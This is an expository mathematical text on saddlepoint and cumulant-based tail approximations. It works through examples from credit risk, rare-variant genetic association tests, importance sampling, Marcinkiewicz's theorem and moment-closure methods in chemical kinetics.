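By the same argument, the relative error stays bounded across the tail more generally if the tilted distribution, rescaled to variance 1, remains well behaved for every t that the tail requires. Its skewness and kurtosis must stay bounded, and it must not split into separate clusters. *Uniform saddlepoint approximations for ratios of quadratic forms* (2008) checks this for another family by working out the limit of the true tail probability divided by its Lugannani–Rice value. *Saddlepoint approximation for moment generating functions of truncated random variables* proves a bounded relative error for quantities it builds from the same formula.

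For a sum of m independent terms, the usual statement of the formula gives an error of order m^(−3/2). Stojmirović and Yu note that the error becomes order 1/m far from the mean, where φ(w)/u dominates. Many users also apply the formula to a single variable. Kato and colleagues remark that this works surprisingly well in finance, despite a lack of theory. For an exponential variable with mean 1, the formula gives 0.00681 for P(X > 5), 1.1% above the exact 0.00674. Kato and colleagues prove a theorem for single variables that are close to normal, with an r-th cumulant of order ε^(r − 2) for some small ε. The correction φ(w)·(1/u − 1/w) is then of order ε, and each later term is of order ε³ or smaller.

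The saddlepoint approximation requires K(t) to be finite around the saddlepoint. For a lognormal or Student t variable, K(t) is infinite for every positive t, so no tilt can move the mean up to the threshold. Even when the tail decays exponentially, the saddlepoint equation K′(t) = x may have no solution. Suppose f(y) is proportional to e^(−y)/(1 + y)³ for positive y. K(t) is infinite for t above 1, and tilting by the largest permitted value, t = 1, gives a density proportional to 1/(1 + y)³, whose mean is 1. The equation therefore has no solution for thresholds x above 1.

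### Credit portfolios

Loan portfolios suit the method because the most they can lose is finite, so K(t) is finite for every t. If loan j costs the bank a_j when it defaults, defaults with probability p_j, and defaults independently of the others, then

K(t) = Σ log(1 − p_j + p_j·e^(a_j·t))

The formula is no harder to compute when the loans differ in size and risk. Martin, who applied the method to credit losses in 1998, warns that one very large exposure makes the approximation less reliable.

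Real defaults are not independent, because a recession raises all the p_j together. Most models include a random risk factor V, such as the state of the economy, and assume that defaults are independent once V is known. The indirect method applies the saddlepoint approximation for each value of V and averages the resulting probabilities. The direct method averages over V first and applies the approximation once, to the K(t) of the total loss. Martin favours the indirect method because it still deals with sums of independent terms, whereas the direct method is more of a black box.

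The saddlepoint method can be checked against an exact answer in CreditRisk+, a standard credit model. In one case, a portfolio of many small, equal loans has ten expected defaults, and every default probability is multiplied by the same random factor V, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The number of defaults then has a geometric distribution, and the probability of at least 50 defaults is (10/11)^50 = 0.00852. If the defaults were independent, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so nearly all the risk comes from V. A normal approximation with the right mean and variance is too low by a factor of about 100. The direct saddlepoint method, adjusted for whole numbers, gives 0.00864, which is 1.4% too high. Adding more loans would not reduce this error, because V affects every loan and so does not average out.

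This example tests the calculation, not the model. In Martin's experience, credit calculations usually go wrong because the modellers overlooked an important source of risk.

### Genetic tests with few cases

The most extensive evidence for the saddlepoint method comes from genome-wide association studies, which test millions of genetic variants for a link with a disease. The standard significance level is 5 × 10⁻⁸. A common test uses the score statistic

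S = Σ G_i·(Y_i − μ_i)

where Y_i is 1 if person i has the disease and 0 otherwise, μ_i is the fitted probability of disease from factors such as age and sex, and G_i is the person's number of copies of the variant, adjusted for those factors. If the variant has no effect, the Y_i behave like independent tosses of coins with known biases. K(t) is then an explicit sum, as for a loan portfolio.

The usual test treats S as normal, which fails badly when both the disease and the variant are rare. Suppose that in a sample of 20,000 people, 40 have the disease and 20 carry one copy of the variant. The expected number of carriers with the disease is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Two such carriers would be 9.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a normal curve gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²³. The actual chance of two or more is 7 in 10,000. With a million such variants, the test would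 produce about 700 false discoveries.

In *A Fast and Accurate Algorithm to Test for Binary Phenotypes*, Dey, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) simulated a billion variants with no effect and counted how often each test reported an association at the 5 × 10⁻⁸ significance level.

| Cases and controls | False-positive rate, normal | False-positive rate, saddlepoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 18,000 | 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
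| 40 and 19,960 | 1.33 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The normal test's false positive rate is 32 times the nominal rate with 2,000 cases and 26,600 times with 40. A calibrated test would produce 50 false positives in a billion, give or take about 7. The saddlepoint test produced 49 and 35, so it is accurate with 2,000 cases and probably a little cautious with 40. The main alternative, Firth's test, adds a penalty to the regression to reduce bias. Its false positive rate was 78 in a billion with 40 cases. Testing 10 million variants against 1,500 traits would take 117 processor-years with Firth's test and 1.09 with the fast version of the saddlepoint test.

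Dey and colleagues use a variant of the Lugannani–Rice formula due to Ole Barndorff-Nielsen:

P(X > x) ≈ 1 − Φ(w + log(u/w)/w)

In the gamma example, the approximation's errors are 0.09% at 20 and 0.14% at 30. Switching to a normal approximation within two standard deviations of the mean saves time and avoids the rounding problem.

Individual p-values can still be inaccurate. For the two carriers with the disease, Barndorff-Nielsen's formula gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter of the true 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, because it treats a count as continuous. The version for whole numbers gives 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, but after adjusting for age and sex, S usually no longer takes values on a lattice. The error doesn't affect significance here, since both values are far above 5 × 10⁻⁸.

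Zhou, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiently controlling for case-control imbalance and sample relatedness*, extended the test to samples that include relatives. They applied their program, SAIGE, to 408,961 people in the UK Biobank, where 86% of the disease traits have fewer than one case per 99 controls. They measured calibration with an inflation factor, which compares the test statistics with what chance would produce and should be close to 1. For colorectal cancer, with 84 controls per case, the factor for rare variants was 1.68 without the saddlepoint correction and 0.99 with it. They measured it at the 0.001 quantile of the p-values, so a factor of 1.68 means that one variant in a thousand had a p-value below 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 0.001. For thyroid cancer, with 358 cases and 1,138 controls per case, the factor was about 4 to 5 without the correction and very close to 1 with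 it.

Tests that combine all the variants in a gene are harder to calibrate. *Computationally efficient meta-analysis of gene-based tests using summary statistics* compares a correction for each variant with a correction for the combined test. Using both corrections was sometimes too conservative for simple burden tests, which add up a person's rare variants, but another type of test needed both.

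### Sums that are independent given the data

Classical proofs of the saddlepoint approximation assume that the terms of the sum are either smooth or on a lattice, but in many statistical tests they are neither. For example, a sign-flipping test checks whether measurements are symmetric about zero by randomly flipping their signs many times and counting how often the new average is at least as large as the observed one. Given the data, the flipped average is a sum of independent terms, but it takes a finite number of irregularly spaced values.

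Niu, Ray Choudhury and Katsevich (2025), in *The saddlepoint approximation for averages of conditionally independent random variables*, prove that the relative error of the Lugannani–Rice formula goes to zero in such cases without any smoothness or lattice condition. The terms must have tails that decay at least exponentially, or bounds that are not too large on average, and their average variance must not vanish. Robinson's formula has the same guarantee. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it requires the threshold for the average to approach the mean, however slowly, as n grows. It therefore does not cover thresholds at a fixed multiple of the mean, as in the gamma example if the thresholds 20 and 30 grew in proportion to the number of waiting times. The theorem also sets the probability at the mean to exactly 1/2, which is correct in the limit but 9% too high for the gamma variable.

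Niu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Saddlepoint approximations for plug-in resampling*, obtain a bound on the relative error of roughly order 1/√n. Proofs based on Edgeworth expansions can reach order 1/n, but they need conditions that are hard to verify when the distribution of the terms depends on a model fitted to the data. The conditions for the weaker bound can be checked, and it still holds as the threshold moves into the tail at a moderate rate.

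Niu, Huang and their co-authors also show that the genetic test of Dey and colleagues gives nearly the p-value obtained by redrawing every person's disease status from its fitted probability infinitely many times. Dey and colleagues had cited a general error bound of order n^(−3/2), but Niu, Huang and their co-authors say nobody had established the accuracy of these approximations in genetic tests. Their proof concerns the Lugannani–Rice formula, so it does not strictly cover Barndorff-Nielsen's version or the shortcuts in the software, though the difference was negligible in their numerical comparison. In a separate application to experiments that switch genes off in single cells, replacing resampling with the saddlepoint formula made a test up to 250 times faster.

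### Tilting as an importance sampler

The tilted distribution can also serve as the sampling distribution in importance sampling. Draw Y_1, …, Y_N from f_t, and average the weights that undo the tilt over the draws that exceed the threshold:

estimate = (1/N) Σ e^(K(t) − t·Y_i), summed over the draws with Y_i > x

Importance sampling from the tilted distribution gives an estimate whose expected value is exactly P(X > x), whether or not that distribution is close to normal. We can therefore use it to check a saddlepoint estimate if we know K(t) and can draw from the tilted distribution.

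For P(X > 30) in the gamma example, each draw is the sum of ten exponential waiting times, each with mean 3. About half the draws exceed 30, and each of those contributes 3¹⁰·e^(−2Y/3), which is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 790 draws, compared with 14 million for plain sampling. For P(X > 20), with t = 0.5, the same precision takes about 410 draws instead of 20,000. The number of draws needed rises slowly as the event becomes rarer.

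A single tilt can fail badly when the event has several separate causes. Suppose a fault occurs when the total waiting time is above 30 or below 1.5. The lower part has probability 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, which brings the probability of a fault to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵. Tilting to a mean of 30 reduces the probability of a total below 1.5 to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per draw, so a run of 10,000 draws will almost certainly contain none. The estimate is then near 7.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is 37% too low, and its apparent standard error is small because all the observed weights are similar. If a draw lands below 1.5, its weight is at least 21,700, which raises the estimated probability above 2. The variance of this estimator is nearly 9,000 times that of plain sampling.

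The remedy is to draw from a mixture of tilts, one for each cause, and to weight each draw by the original density divided by the mixture density. With half the draws tilted to a mean of 30 and half to a mean of 1.5, a draw's weight in either part of the event is at most twice what it would be under the tilt meant for that part. For a loan portfolio, one might use a separate tilt for each industry whose defaults alone could cause the loss. Someone has to identify the causes before sampling, because a cause that no tilt covers may never appear in the draws.

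## Setting the higher cumulants to zero

Someone who wants to use the saddlepoint method with only four cumulants can keep the first four terms of the power series for K(t) and drop the rest. This leaves a polynomial, the truncated K(t):

K̃(t) = κ1·t + κ2·t²/2 + κ3·t³/6 + κ4·t⁴/24

No probability distribution has K̃ as its cumulant generating function unless κ3 and κ4 are both zero, but the polynomial can still give useful tail estimates. Physicists and chemists make the same truncation in equations for how cumulants change over time, where it has sometimes produced negative energies and variances.

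### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that if K(t) is a polynomial near t = 0, its degree is at most two, so the distribution is normal or constant. Any other distribution whose cumulants all exist has infinitely many nonzero ones.

The proof evaluates M at complex numbers s = a + ib. Suppose all cumulants above the n-th are zero. The m-th moment is a sum of products of cumulants, one for each way of dividing a set of m elements into blocks. A product is zero if its division has a block larger than n. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) counts the remaining divisions and finds that the m-th moment grows more slowly than m!. The power series for M(s) therefore converges for every complex s, and M(s) = e^(K(s)) everywhere.

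Since e^(ibX) always has absolute value 1, averaging e^(aX)·e^(ibX) cannot give anything larger in absolute value than averaging e^(aX) alone. So |M(a + ib)| ≤ M(a), or in terms of K,

Re K(a + ib) ≤ K(a).

A polynomial of degree m ≥ 3 violates this inequality far from the origin. Let its leading term be c·s^m with c positive. On the ray at angle 2π/m to the positive real axis, s^m is real and positive, so at distance r the left side is about c·r^m. The right side is only about c·r^m·cos^m(2π/m), or of lower order, because a = r·cos(2π/m) is closer to zero than s. If c is negative, the ray at angle π/m gives the same contradiction. For m = 2 and positive c, the first ray lies along the real axis, where the two sides are equal, so the argument does not rule out normal distributions.

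For the gamma example, the truncated polynomial is K̃(t) = 10t + 5t² + (10/3)t³ + 2.5t⁴. At t = 2i its real part is −20 + 40 = 20. If K̃ were the cumulant generating function of a random variable X, the average of e^(2iX) would have absolute value e^20, or about 485 million. This is impossible, because e^(2iX) always has absolute value 1 and so its average has absolute value at most 1.

Marcinkiewicz's theorem rules out only an infinite run of zeros. For example, the inequalities that the first six moments must satisfy show that some distribution has the same first four cumulants as the gamma variable and fifth and sixth cumulants of zero. *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (2019) studies how many zeros can follow a non-zero cumulant, which the theorem leaves open.

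There is also an approximate version of the theorem. The exponential of a polynomial is never zero, so the zeros of a characteristic function ψ(t) measure how far it is from that form. In *Stability in the Marcinkiewicz theorem*, Eremenko and Fryntov (2021) assume that ψ extends to all complex t without growing too fast and has no zeros whose real part lies between −δ and δ. They prove that the distribution function of the standardised X differs from the normal one by at most a constant divided by σδ. For n tosses of a fair coin, the nearest zeros are at ±π and σ is √n/2, so the bound is of order 1/√n. No bound of a smaller order could hold, because the distribution function has jumps of that size.

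### A tail estimate from the polynomial

One can still put K̃ into the saddlepoint formulas. Easton and Ronchetti (1986), in *General Saddlepoint Approximations with Applications to L Statistics*, did so for statistics such as trimmed means, which discard the largest and smallest observations. The exact K(t) of such a statistic is rarely available, but approximations to its first few cumulants are. Easton and Ronchetti compared the approximate densities with exact ones and found them accurate even for very small samples. Gatto and Ronchetti (1996), in *General Saddlepoint Approximations of Marginal Densities and Tail Probabilities*, extended the approach to tail probabilities of general nonlinear statistics.

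In the gamma example, the saddlepoint equation K̃′(t) = x becomes

10·(1 + t + t² + t³) = x

whose left side is the start of the series for the true K′(t) = 10/(1 − t). The Lugannani–Rice formula then needs these numbers:

| | x = 20 | x = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5437 | 0.8105 |
| K̃(t) | 7.669 | 14.244 |
| w | 2.532 | 4.488 |
| K̃″(t) | 29.74 | 45.92 |
| u | 2.965 | 5.493 |
| Estimate | 0.00474 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
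| Exact | 0.00500 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The estimate is 5% too low at 20 and too low by a factor of 2.5 at 30. The Edgeworth formula with the same four cumulants was too low by a factor of 160 at 30. Most of the error comes from the exponent. Every omitted cumulant of the gamma variable is positive, so K̃ lies below K for positive t. At 30 this changes the exponent K(t) − tx from −9.01 to −10.07, which lowers the estimate by a factor of 2.9. The tilted variance K̃″ is also too small, which offsets part of this error.

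More cumulants help in this case:

| Cumulants used | P(X > 20) | Error | P(X > 30) | Exact ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.00078 | −84% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 56,000 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | −26% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 |
| 4 | 0.0047 | −5% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.0050 | +0.3% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.0051 | +1% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 |
| All | 0.0050 | +0.04% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 |

The estimates approach the full saddlepoint result because the power series for K(t) converges for t between −1 and 1, and the true saddlepoint 1 − 10/x is always below 1. For coin tosses, however, the power series diverges for t beyond π, even though K(t) is finite at every real t, because M is zero at s = iπ and its logarithm becomes infinite there. The saddlepoint passes π when the threshold exceeds 95.9% heads, and past that point adding cumulants eventually makes K̃ worse.

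For the sum of five exponential waiting times minus the sum of five others, the truncated saddlepoint estimate of the probability of exceeding 20 is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of 3.7. The Edgeworth estimate is too low by a factor of 170, and solving the Cornish–Fisher formula for the probability gives an estimate that is too high by a factor of 5. Cornish–Fisher was off by only 9% for the gamma variable at 30, so its error changes much more between the two examples than the truncated saddlepoint's does.

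### When the polynomial stops being convex

A true K(t) is convex because K″(t) is the variance of the tilted distribution. The second derivative of the fourth-order polynomial is

K̃″(t) = κ2 + κ3·t + κ4·t²/2

and nothing forces it to stay positive. A quadratic is positive everywhere if its leading coefficient is positive and it has no real roots. The discriminant here is κ3² − 2κ2κ4, so the condition is

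κ3² < 2κ2κ4, or equivalently γ1² < 2γ2.

The gamma example satisfies the condition, with 400 on the left and 1,200 on the right. Every other gamma variable does too, since γ2 = 1.5·γ1² throughout the family, though all of them failed the corresponding test for Cornish–Fisher quantiles. Summing n independent copies of a variable doesn't affect whether the condition holds, because γ1² and γ2 both shrink like 1/n.

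A distribution with negative excess kurtosis always violates the condition. For ten tosses of a fair coin, κ2 is 2.5 and κ4 is −1.25, so

K̃′(t) = 5 + 2.5t − 0.208t³.

This rises to 8.33 at t = 2 and then falls. The saddlepoint equation has no positive solution for nine heads, although nine or more heads come up about 1% of the time.

The condition can also fail when the kurtosis is positive, and the formula can then give a badly wrong probability, which is worse than no answer. Suppose that each of 20 trials succeeds with probability 0.2. The number of successes has γ1² = 0.1125 and γ2 = 0.0125, so the condition fails. As t decreases from zero, K̃′ falls from the mean of 4 to about 1.2 and then rises. Estimating the probability of at most one success requires solving K̃′(t) = 1. The true saddlepoint is −1.56, but the polynomial's only solution is near t = −41.5. There the saddlepoint formula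 gives a probability below 10^(−1,900) for an event whose true probability is 6.9%.

The polynomial needs to be convex only between zero and the saddlepoint of the estimate being made. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, it again stops being convex at t = 2, but the saddlepoint for 65 heads is 0.62. With four cumulants, the version of the formula for whole numbers gives a probability of 0.00176 for at least 65 heads, which is correct to three figures. A user can therefore keep the plain polynomial if K̃″ is positive from zero to the saddlepoint.

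### Damping the higher terms

Wang (1992), in *General saddlepoint approximations in the bootstrap*, modified Easton and Ronchetti's method to prevent such failures. The modification damps the cubic and quartic terms:

K̃_c(t) = κ1·t + κ2·t²/2 + e^(−c·t²)·(κ3·t³/6 + κ4·t⁴/24)

with c large enough to make the function convex. Near zero the damping factor is close to 1 and the first four cumulants still have almost their full effect. Far from zero only the quadratic remains, so the saddlepoint equation has a solution for every x.

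In the example with 20 trials, c = 0.04 is enough if we damp each trial's K̃ before adding them up. The saddlepoint moves to −1.49, close to the true value, and the whole-number formula gives a probability of 0.067 for at most one success, compared with the exact 0.069. The formula gives 0.074 with the full K(t), so the damped version's closer agreement is partly luck. But a large c removes information. Where the damping factor is small, the estimate moves back towards the normal approximation that the higher cumulants were meant to correct.

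Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *An Extended Empirical Saddlepoint Approximation for Intractable Likelihoods*, apply a related idea to simulated data. With m simulated values s_1, …, s_m, one can estimate K(t) by

K̂(t) = log((e^(t·s_1) + … + e^(t·s_m))/m).

K̂ is the cumulant generating function of a random draw from the m simulated values, so it is convex. But K̂′(t) is a weighted average of those values, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The saddlepoint equation therefore has no solution for a threshold above that value, which is usually where a rare-event estimate is needed.

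Their solution mixes K̂ with the K(t) of a normal distribution that has the sample's mean and variance. For a single variable, the weight on K̂ is

g = [(1 + z² + z⁴/2)·e^(−z²)]^a

where z is the threshold's distance from the sample mean in standard deviations and a is a tuning constant. Apart from a small adjustment to the variance, this multiplies every cumulant from the third onward by g. The damping therefore depends on the threshold, whereas in Wang's version it depends on t.

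With a = 1, the weight at z = 3.16 is 0.3%, so the estimate there is practically normal. With a = 0.1, the weight is 55% at z = 3.16 and 4% at z = 6.32. Fasiolo and colleagues choose a by cross-validation, which measures how well the density fits simulated values left out of the calculation. Very few of those values lie in the far tail, so the fit there has little effect on the choice of a. This suits their purpose, fitting complex models in ecology. An optimiser may start from parameters that make the observed data look impossible, and it then needs a very low likelihood instead of an undefined one. In their example of a population that booms and crashes, the method fits two very skewed distributions much better than a normal curve does. This example does not show that a tail probability at z = 6 would be accurate.

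Another option is to borrow K(t) from a similar distribution with a simpler formula. Kolassa does this in *Saddlepoint Approximations in the Case of Intractable Cumulant Generating Functions* for the logistic distribution, whose saddlepoint equation has no explicit solution. He finds an approximate saddlepoint from the double exponential's L(t) = −log(1 − t²), then puts it into the true K(t) and corrects for the mismatch. This works well even though the double exponential has variance 2 and the logistic has variance 3.29. When he multiplied L by a constant to make the variances equal, the approximation became poor, because K and L go to infinity at the same rate at t = ±1 and the rescaling changed L's rate. For large thresholds, the behaviour of K(t) near its singularity matters more than the low cumulants, and the polynomial left by setting the higher cumulants to zero has no singularity.

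### Equations that never close

So far the low cumulants were known. In many physical systems they are not, and the equations that should determine them contain higher cumulants.

Take a cell that produces proteins in random bursts, where proteins disappear whenever two of them pair up. The rate of pairing depends on the number of pairs, which involves the square of the protein count. Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2014), in *Validity conditions for moment closure approximations in stochastic chemical kinetics*, derive the equations for this system. With an average burst of 20 proteins, the mean μ and variance V satisfy

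dμ/dτ = 20k + 2μ − 2μ² − 2V

dV/dτ = 780k + 4μ(μ − 1) + 8(1 − μ)V − 4κ3

where τ is rescaled time and k measures how fast bursts arrive relative to pairing. The equation for the mean contains the variance, the one for the variance contains κ3, and the one for κ3 contains κ4. The chain never ends. Cumulant-neglect closure cuts it by setting all cumulants above some order to zero. Here a second-order closure deletes the term −4κ3 and leaves two equations for two unknowns.

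Turbulence theorists tried setting higher cumulants to zero in the 1940s and 1950s. Fluid equations contain products of velocities, so the equation for the average product of two velocities involves products of three, and the equation for three involves products of four. The quasi-normal theory kept the third cumulants, because they transfer energy between eddies of different sizes, and set the fourth to zero. When Ogura solved the resulting equations numerically in 1963, the energy became negative for some eddy sizes, which is impossible because energy is an average of squared velocities. In real turbulence, the fourth cumulants limit the growth of the third. Without them, the third cumulants grew until they transferred more energy out of some eddies than those eddies contained. Orszag later added a damping term to limit this growth.

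Peter Hänggi and Peter Talkner pointed out in 1980 that, by Marcinkiewicz's theorem, a chain cut off at any order above the second cannot describe a nonnegative probability distribution. This inconsistency does not reliably show whether a calculation will work. The fourth-order saddlepoint estimate for the gamma variable has the same inconsistency, but is only 5% off at 20. A second-order closure is consistent with a normal distribution as long as the variance is positive, yet it fails in the chemical tests below.

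For counts, one can avoid the theorem by using factorial cumulants, which come from the power series of log E[(1 + s)^X] in s instead of log E[e^(tX)] in t. *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions* notes that for random sets of points, one can set the factorial cumulants above second order to zero if the remaining ones satisfy certain constraints. If individuals, couples and groups of three enter a shop independently at random, the number of people who enter has no nonzero factorial cumulants above the third, although infinitely many of its ordinary cumulants are nonzero.

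### Tests in chemical kinetics

Schnoerr and colleagues checked when cumulant-neglect closures give results that are at least possible. In the systems they studied, the true moments settle to the same steady state from any starting point, so they required a closure's moments to do the same. They also required that the means and even-order central moments never become negative.

The real bursty protein system has a steady state for every k, but the second-order closure has no acceptable steady state when k is below about 70. For k between 70 and 85 the closure has one, but solutions that start with few proteins grow without bound. At k = 20, the third-order closure settles at a negative variance.

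They repeated the test on two other systems, both chemical reactions. The Schlögl model can settle at either of two concentrations, according to its equations without random noise. The concentrations in the Brusselator oscillate. For one set of reaction rates, the table gives the range in which each closure met the requirements.

| Order of closure | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty proteins: smallest valid mean count | 26 | 31 | 61 | 75 |
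| Schlögl model: valid volumes | 3.3–147 | 2.1–346 | 2.8–530 | 5.6–707 |
| Brusselator: valid volumes | 1.4–22 | 0.41–89 | 0.57–320 | 0.79–4,900 |

For the proteins, higher-order closures are more accurate where they work, but they work only at larger molecule numbers. This restriction matters in practice because cells often contain only a few copies of a protein. In the other two systems, raising the order greatly extends the upper limit. Above that limit, the closure for the Brusselator wrongly predicts that the average concentrations oscillate forever. Individual runs do oscillate, but they drift out of step, so their average settles.

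The second-order closure has no valid range for eight of twelve further sets of reaction rates in the Brusselator and one of eight in the Schlögl model. Schnoerr and colleagues also computed the neglected cumulants of the Schlögl model exactly and found no sudden change at the volume where the closure breaks down, so monitoring the size of those cumulants would give no warning. They recommend comparing the solution with those of higher-order closures, because the false steady states and oscillations move or disappear as the order rises.

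Other ways of closing the equations did no better overall. Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2015), in *Comparison of different moment-closure approximations for stochastic chemical kinetics*, tested second-order closures that take the higher moments from a Poisson or log-normal distribution, or that set central moments to zero instead of cumulants. The closures were similarly accurate where all of them gave physically possible results. Cumulant neglect had the widest valid range overall, although the Poisson closure was about as good in a system with two stable states. In a model of enzymes that switch a protein on and off, cumulant neglect gave a valid steady state for every setting tested, while the Poisson and log-normal closures failed for many. But in the system with two stable states, all three closures had three steady states at large volumes, one more than the equations without noise,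 and the extra one persisted up to a volume of 10¹⁰.

The true distribution of the Schlögl model has two peaks at volumes above 30. From a volume of about 150, each of the two false steady states of the second-order closure approximates the mean and variance of one peak. Schnoerr and colleagues knew of no way to get the probability of each peak from the closure, so they took it from the exact solution to reconstruct the whole distribution.

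## How far into the tail each approximation holds

The accuracy of a tail formula for a sum of n independent terms depends on how fast the threshold moves outward as n grows. Let z be the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations of the sum. z stays fixed for central deviations, grows more slowly than √n for moderate deviations, and grows in proportion to √n for large deviations. In the large-deviation case, the threshold for a sum of positive terms is a fixed multiple of the sum's mean.

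For a single problem, with one n and one threshold, the ratio v = z/√n indicates which theory applies. In the gamma example, v is 1 at x = 20 and 2 at x = 30, so both thresholds are large deviations, even though 20 is only 3.16 standard deviations above the mean. In a sum of a million terms, the same distance in standard deviations would give v = 0.003.

### Cramér's theorem

A bound on absolute error is little help in determining how far into the tail an approximation holds. Harald Cramér remarked in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, translated into English in 2018) that the best such bound then available guarantees an accurate normal tail only for z below about half of √(log n), which is 1.9 for a million terms. Cramér worked on insurance mathematics and wanted the probability of much larger total claims.

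His theorem gives the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail. For the standardised sum Z,

P(Z > z)/(1 − Φ(z)) = exp(n·[a3·v³ + a4·v⁴ + a5·v⁵ + …]) · (1 + error)

with a3 = λ3/6 and a4 = (λ4 − 3λ3²)/24, where λ3 and λ4 are the skewness and excess kurtosis of a single term. The sum in square brackets is the Cramér–Petrov series, up to a factor of v³ that some authors take out. Its r-th coefficient depends only on the cumulants up to the r-th. The error is of order v·log n, or of order v if part of each term's distribution has a density.

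The proof uses exponential tilting, as the saddlepoint method does. Tilting gives the exponent K(t) − tx, while the normal tail has the exponent −z²/2. The series is the difference between these exponents, expanded in powers of v.

The theorem requires K(t) to be finite on an interval around zero. Many authors call this Cramér's condition, a name also used for the unrelated smoothness condition in the Edgeworth theorem. The threshold must also satisfy v → 0, so the theorem covers central and moderate deviations. *A note on large deviations in life insurance* (2020) presents Petrov's 1954 extension to terms with different distributions.

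### How many cumulants each depth needs

The r-th term of the exponent is a constant times n·v^r, which equals z^r/n^(r/2 − 1). It is negligible when z is well below n^(1/2 − 1/r). A formula that keeps s cumulants in the exponent first goes wrong at the term with r = s + 1, so it holds for z well below n^(1/2 − 1/(s+1)):

| Cumulants kept | First omitted term | Limit on z | Limit for n = 1,000 | Limit for n = 1,000,000 |
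|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | z³/√n | n^(1/6) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 3 | z⁴/n | n^(1/4) | 5.6 | 32 |
| 4 | z⁵/n^(3/2) | n^(3/10) | 7.9 | 63 |
| 10 | z¹¹/n^(9/2) | n^(9/22) | 17 | 285 |
| All | none | n^(1/2) | 32 | 1,000 |

These limits are orders of magnitude, and the constants depend on the cumulants. *Martingale central limit theorems in p-Wasserstein distance* (2026) states that the normal tail's n^(1/6) range is the best possible in general. When the skewness is zero, the cubic term disappears and the normal tail holds up to n^(1/4). *Mod-phi convergence I* (2013) derives a tail formula that corrects only for the third cumulant, under a condition that amounts to z well below n^(1/4).

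For a sum of a thousand exponential waiting times, the true tail probability at z = 5 is 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. The normal approximation is too low by a factor of 3.2. Including skewness in the exponent makes the estimate 16% too high, and including kurtosis as well makes it 1.2% too low.

The Edgeworth formula with the same four cumulants is 6.7% too low because its polynomial includes only the first few terms of the exponential's series. For skewed summands, extra Edgeworth corrections therefore reduce the error within the n^(1/6) range but do not extend it.

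The Cornish–Fisher formula holds further into the tail. With four cumulants, the first term it omits from the quantile is of order z⁴/n^(3/2). Moving a threshold by a small amount d changes the normal tail by a factor of about e^(−zd), so the omission changes the exponent by about z⁵/n^(3/2). This change is small when z is well below n^(3/10), the same range as for the four-cumulant exponent in the table. The truncated K(t) also has this range, because its exponent agrees with the true one through the fourth power of v.

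No finite number of cumulants is enough when z grows in proportion to √n, because v is then constant and every term of the exponent is a constant times n. Cramér gave a simple reason not to expect a general correction to the normal tail this far out. A sum of bounded terms has a largest possible value, some multiple of √n standard deviations above the mean, and beyond it the true probability is zero while the normal tail is still positive. For fair coin tosses, this maximum is z = √n, when every toss is heads.

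When all of K(t) is known, the Lugannani–Rice formula covers all three kinds of deviation. Kato and colleagues point out that the usual error of order n^(−3/2) applies to a fixed threshold for the average, which is a large deviation, while their own theorem keeps z fixed. The theorem of Niu and colleagues does not extend to large deviations.

### Where the series diverges

For ten exponential waiting times, v equals u = (x − 10)/10, and the exponent in Cramér's theorem is

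10·(u³/3 − u⁴/4 + u⁵/5 − …)

This is the power series of 10·(u²/2 − u + log(1 + u)). *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation* (Döring, Jansen and Schubert, 2021), a survey of tail theorems based on cumulants, works out the same series for a standardised gamma variable. The series converges at u = 1 but diverges for larger u. The table compares it with the truncated K(t) in the Lugannani–Rice formula.

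| Cumulants used | Series, x = 20 | Truncated K(t), x = 20 | Series, x = 30 | Truncated K(t), x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.0037 | 48 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.0047 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.0050 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 | 6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All | 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

At x = 30, adding cumulants makes the series estimates swing between impossible values above 1 and values far too small. The last row replaces the series with its closed form, which is valid at both thresholds. For gamma variables, this gives exactly Robinson's formula from the saddlepoint section.

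Both methods use the same cumulants but expand different functions. The truncated K(t) comes from a series in t with radius of convergence 1, and the saddlepoint t = u/(1 + u) is always below 1. The Cramér–Petrov series uses powers of u instead, so it expands the saddlepoint as u − u² + u³ − …. That expansion converges only for u between −1 and 1 because u/(1 + u) is infinite at u = −1, which corresponds to x = 0, the lower end of the gamma variable's range. A power series around the mean converges equally far in both directions, so the series also stops converging in the upper tail when u reaches 1.

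Even for the truncated K(t), expanding the saddlepoint solution in powers of u limits the range of u it can handle. With four cumulants, the saddlepoint equation is t + t² + t³ = u. One can solve it numerically for any u, but the power series for the solution converges only for u up to 1/3.

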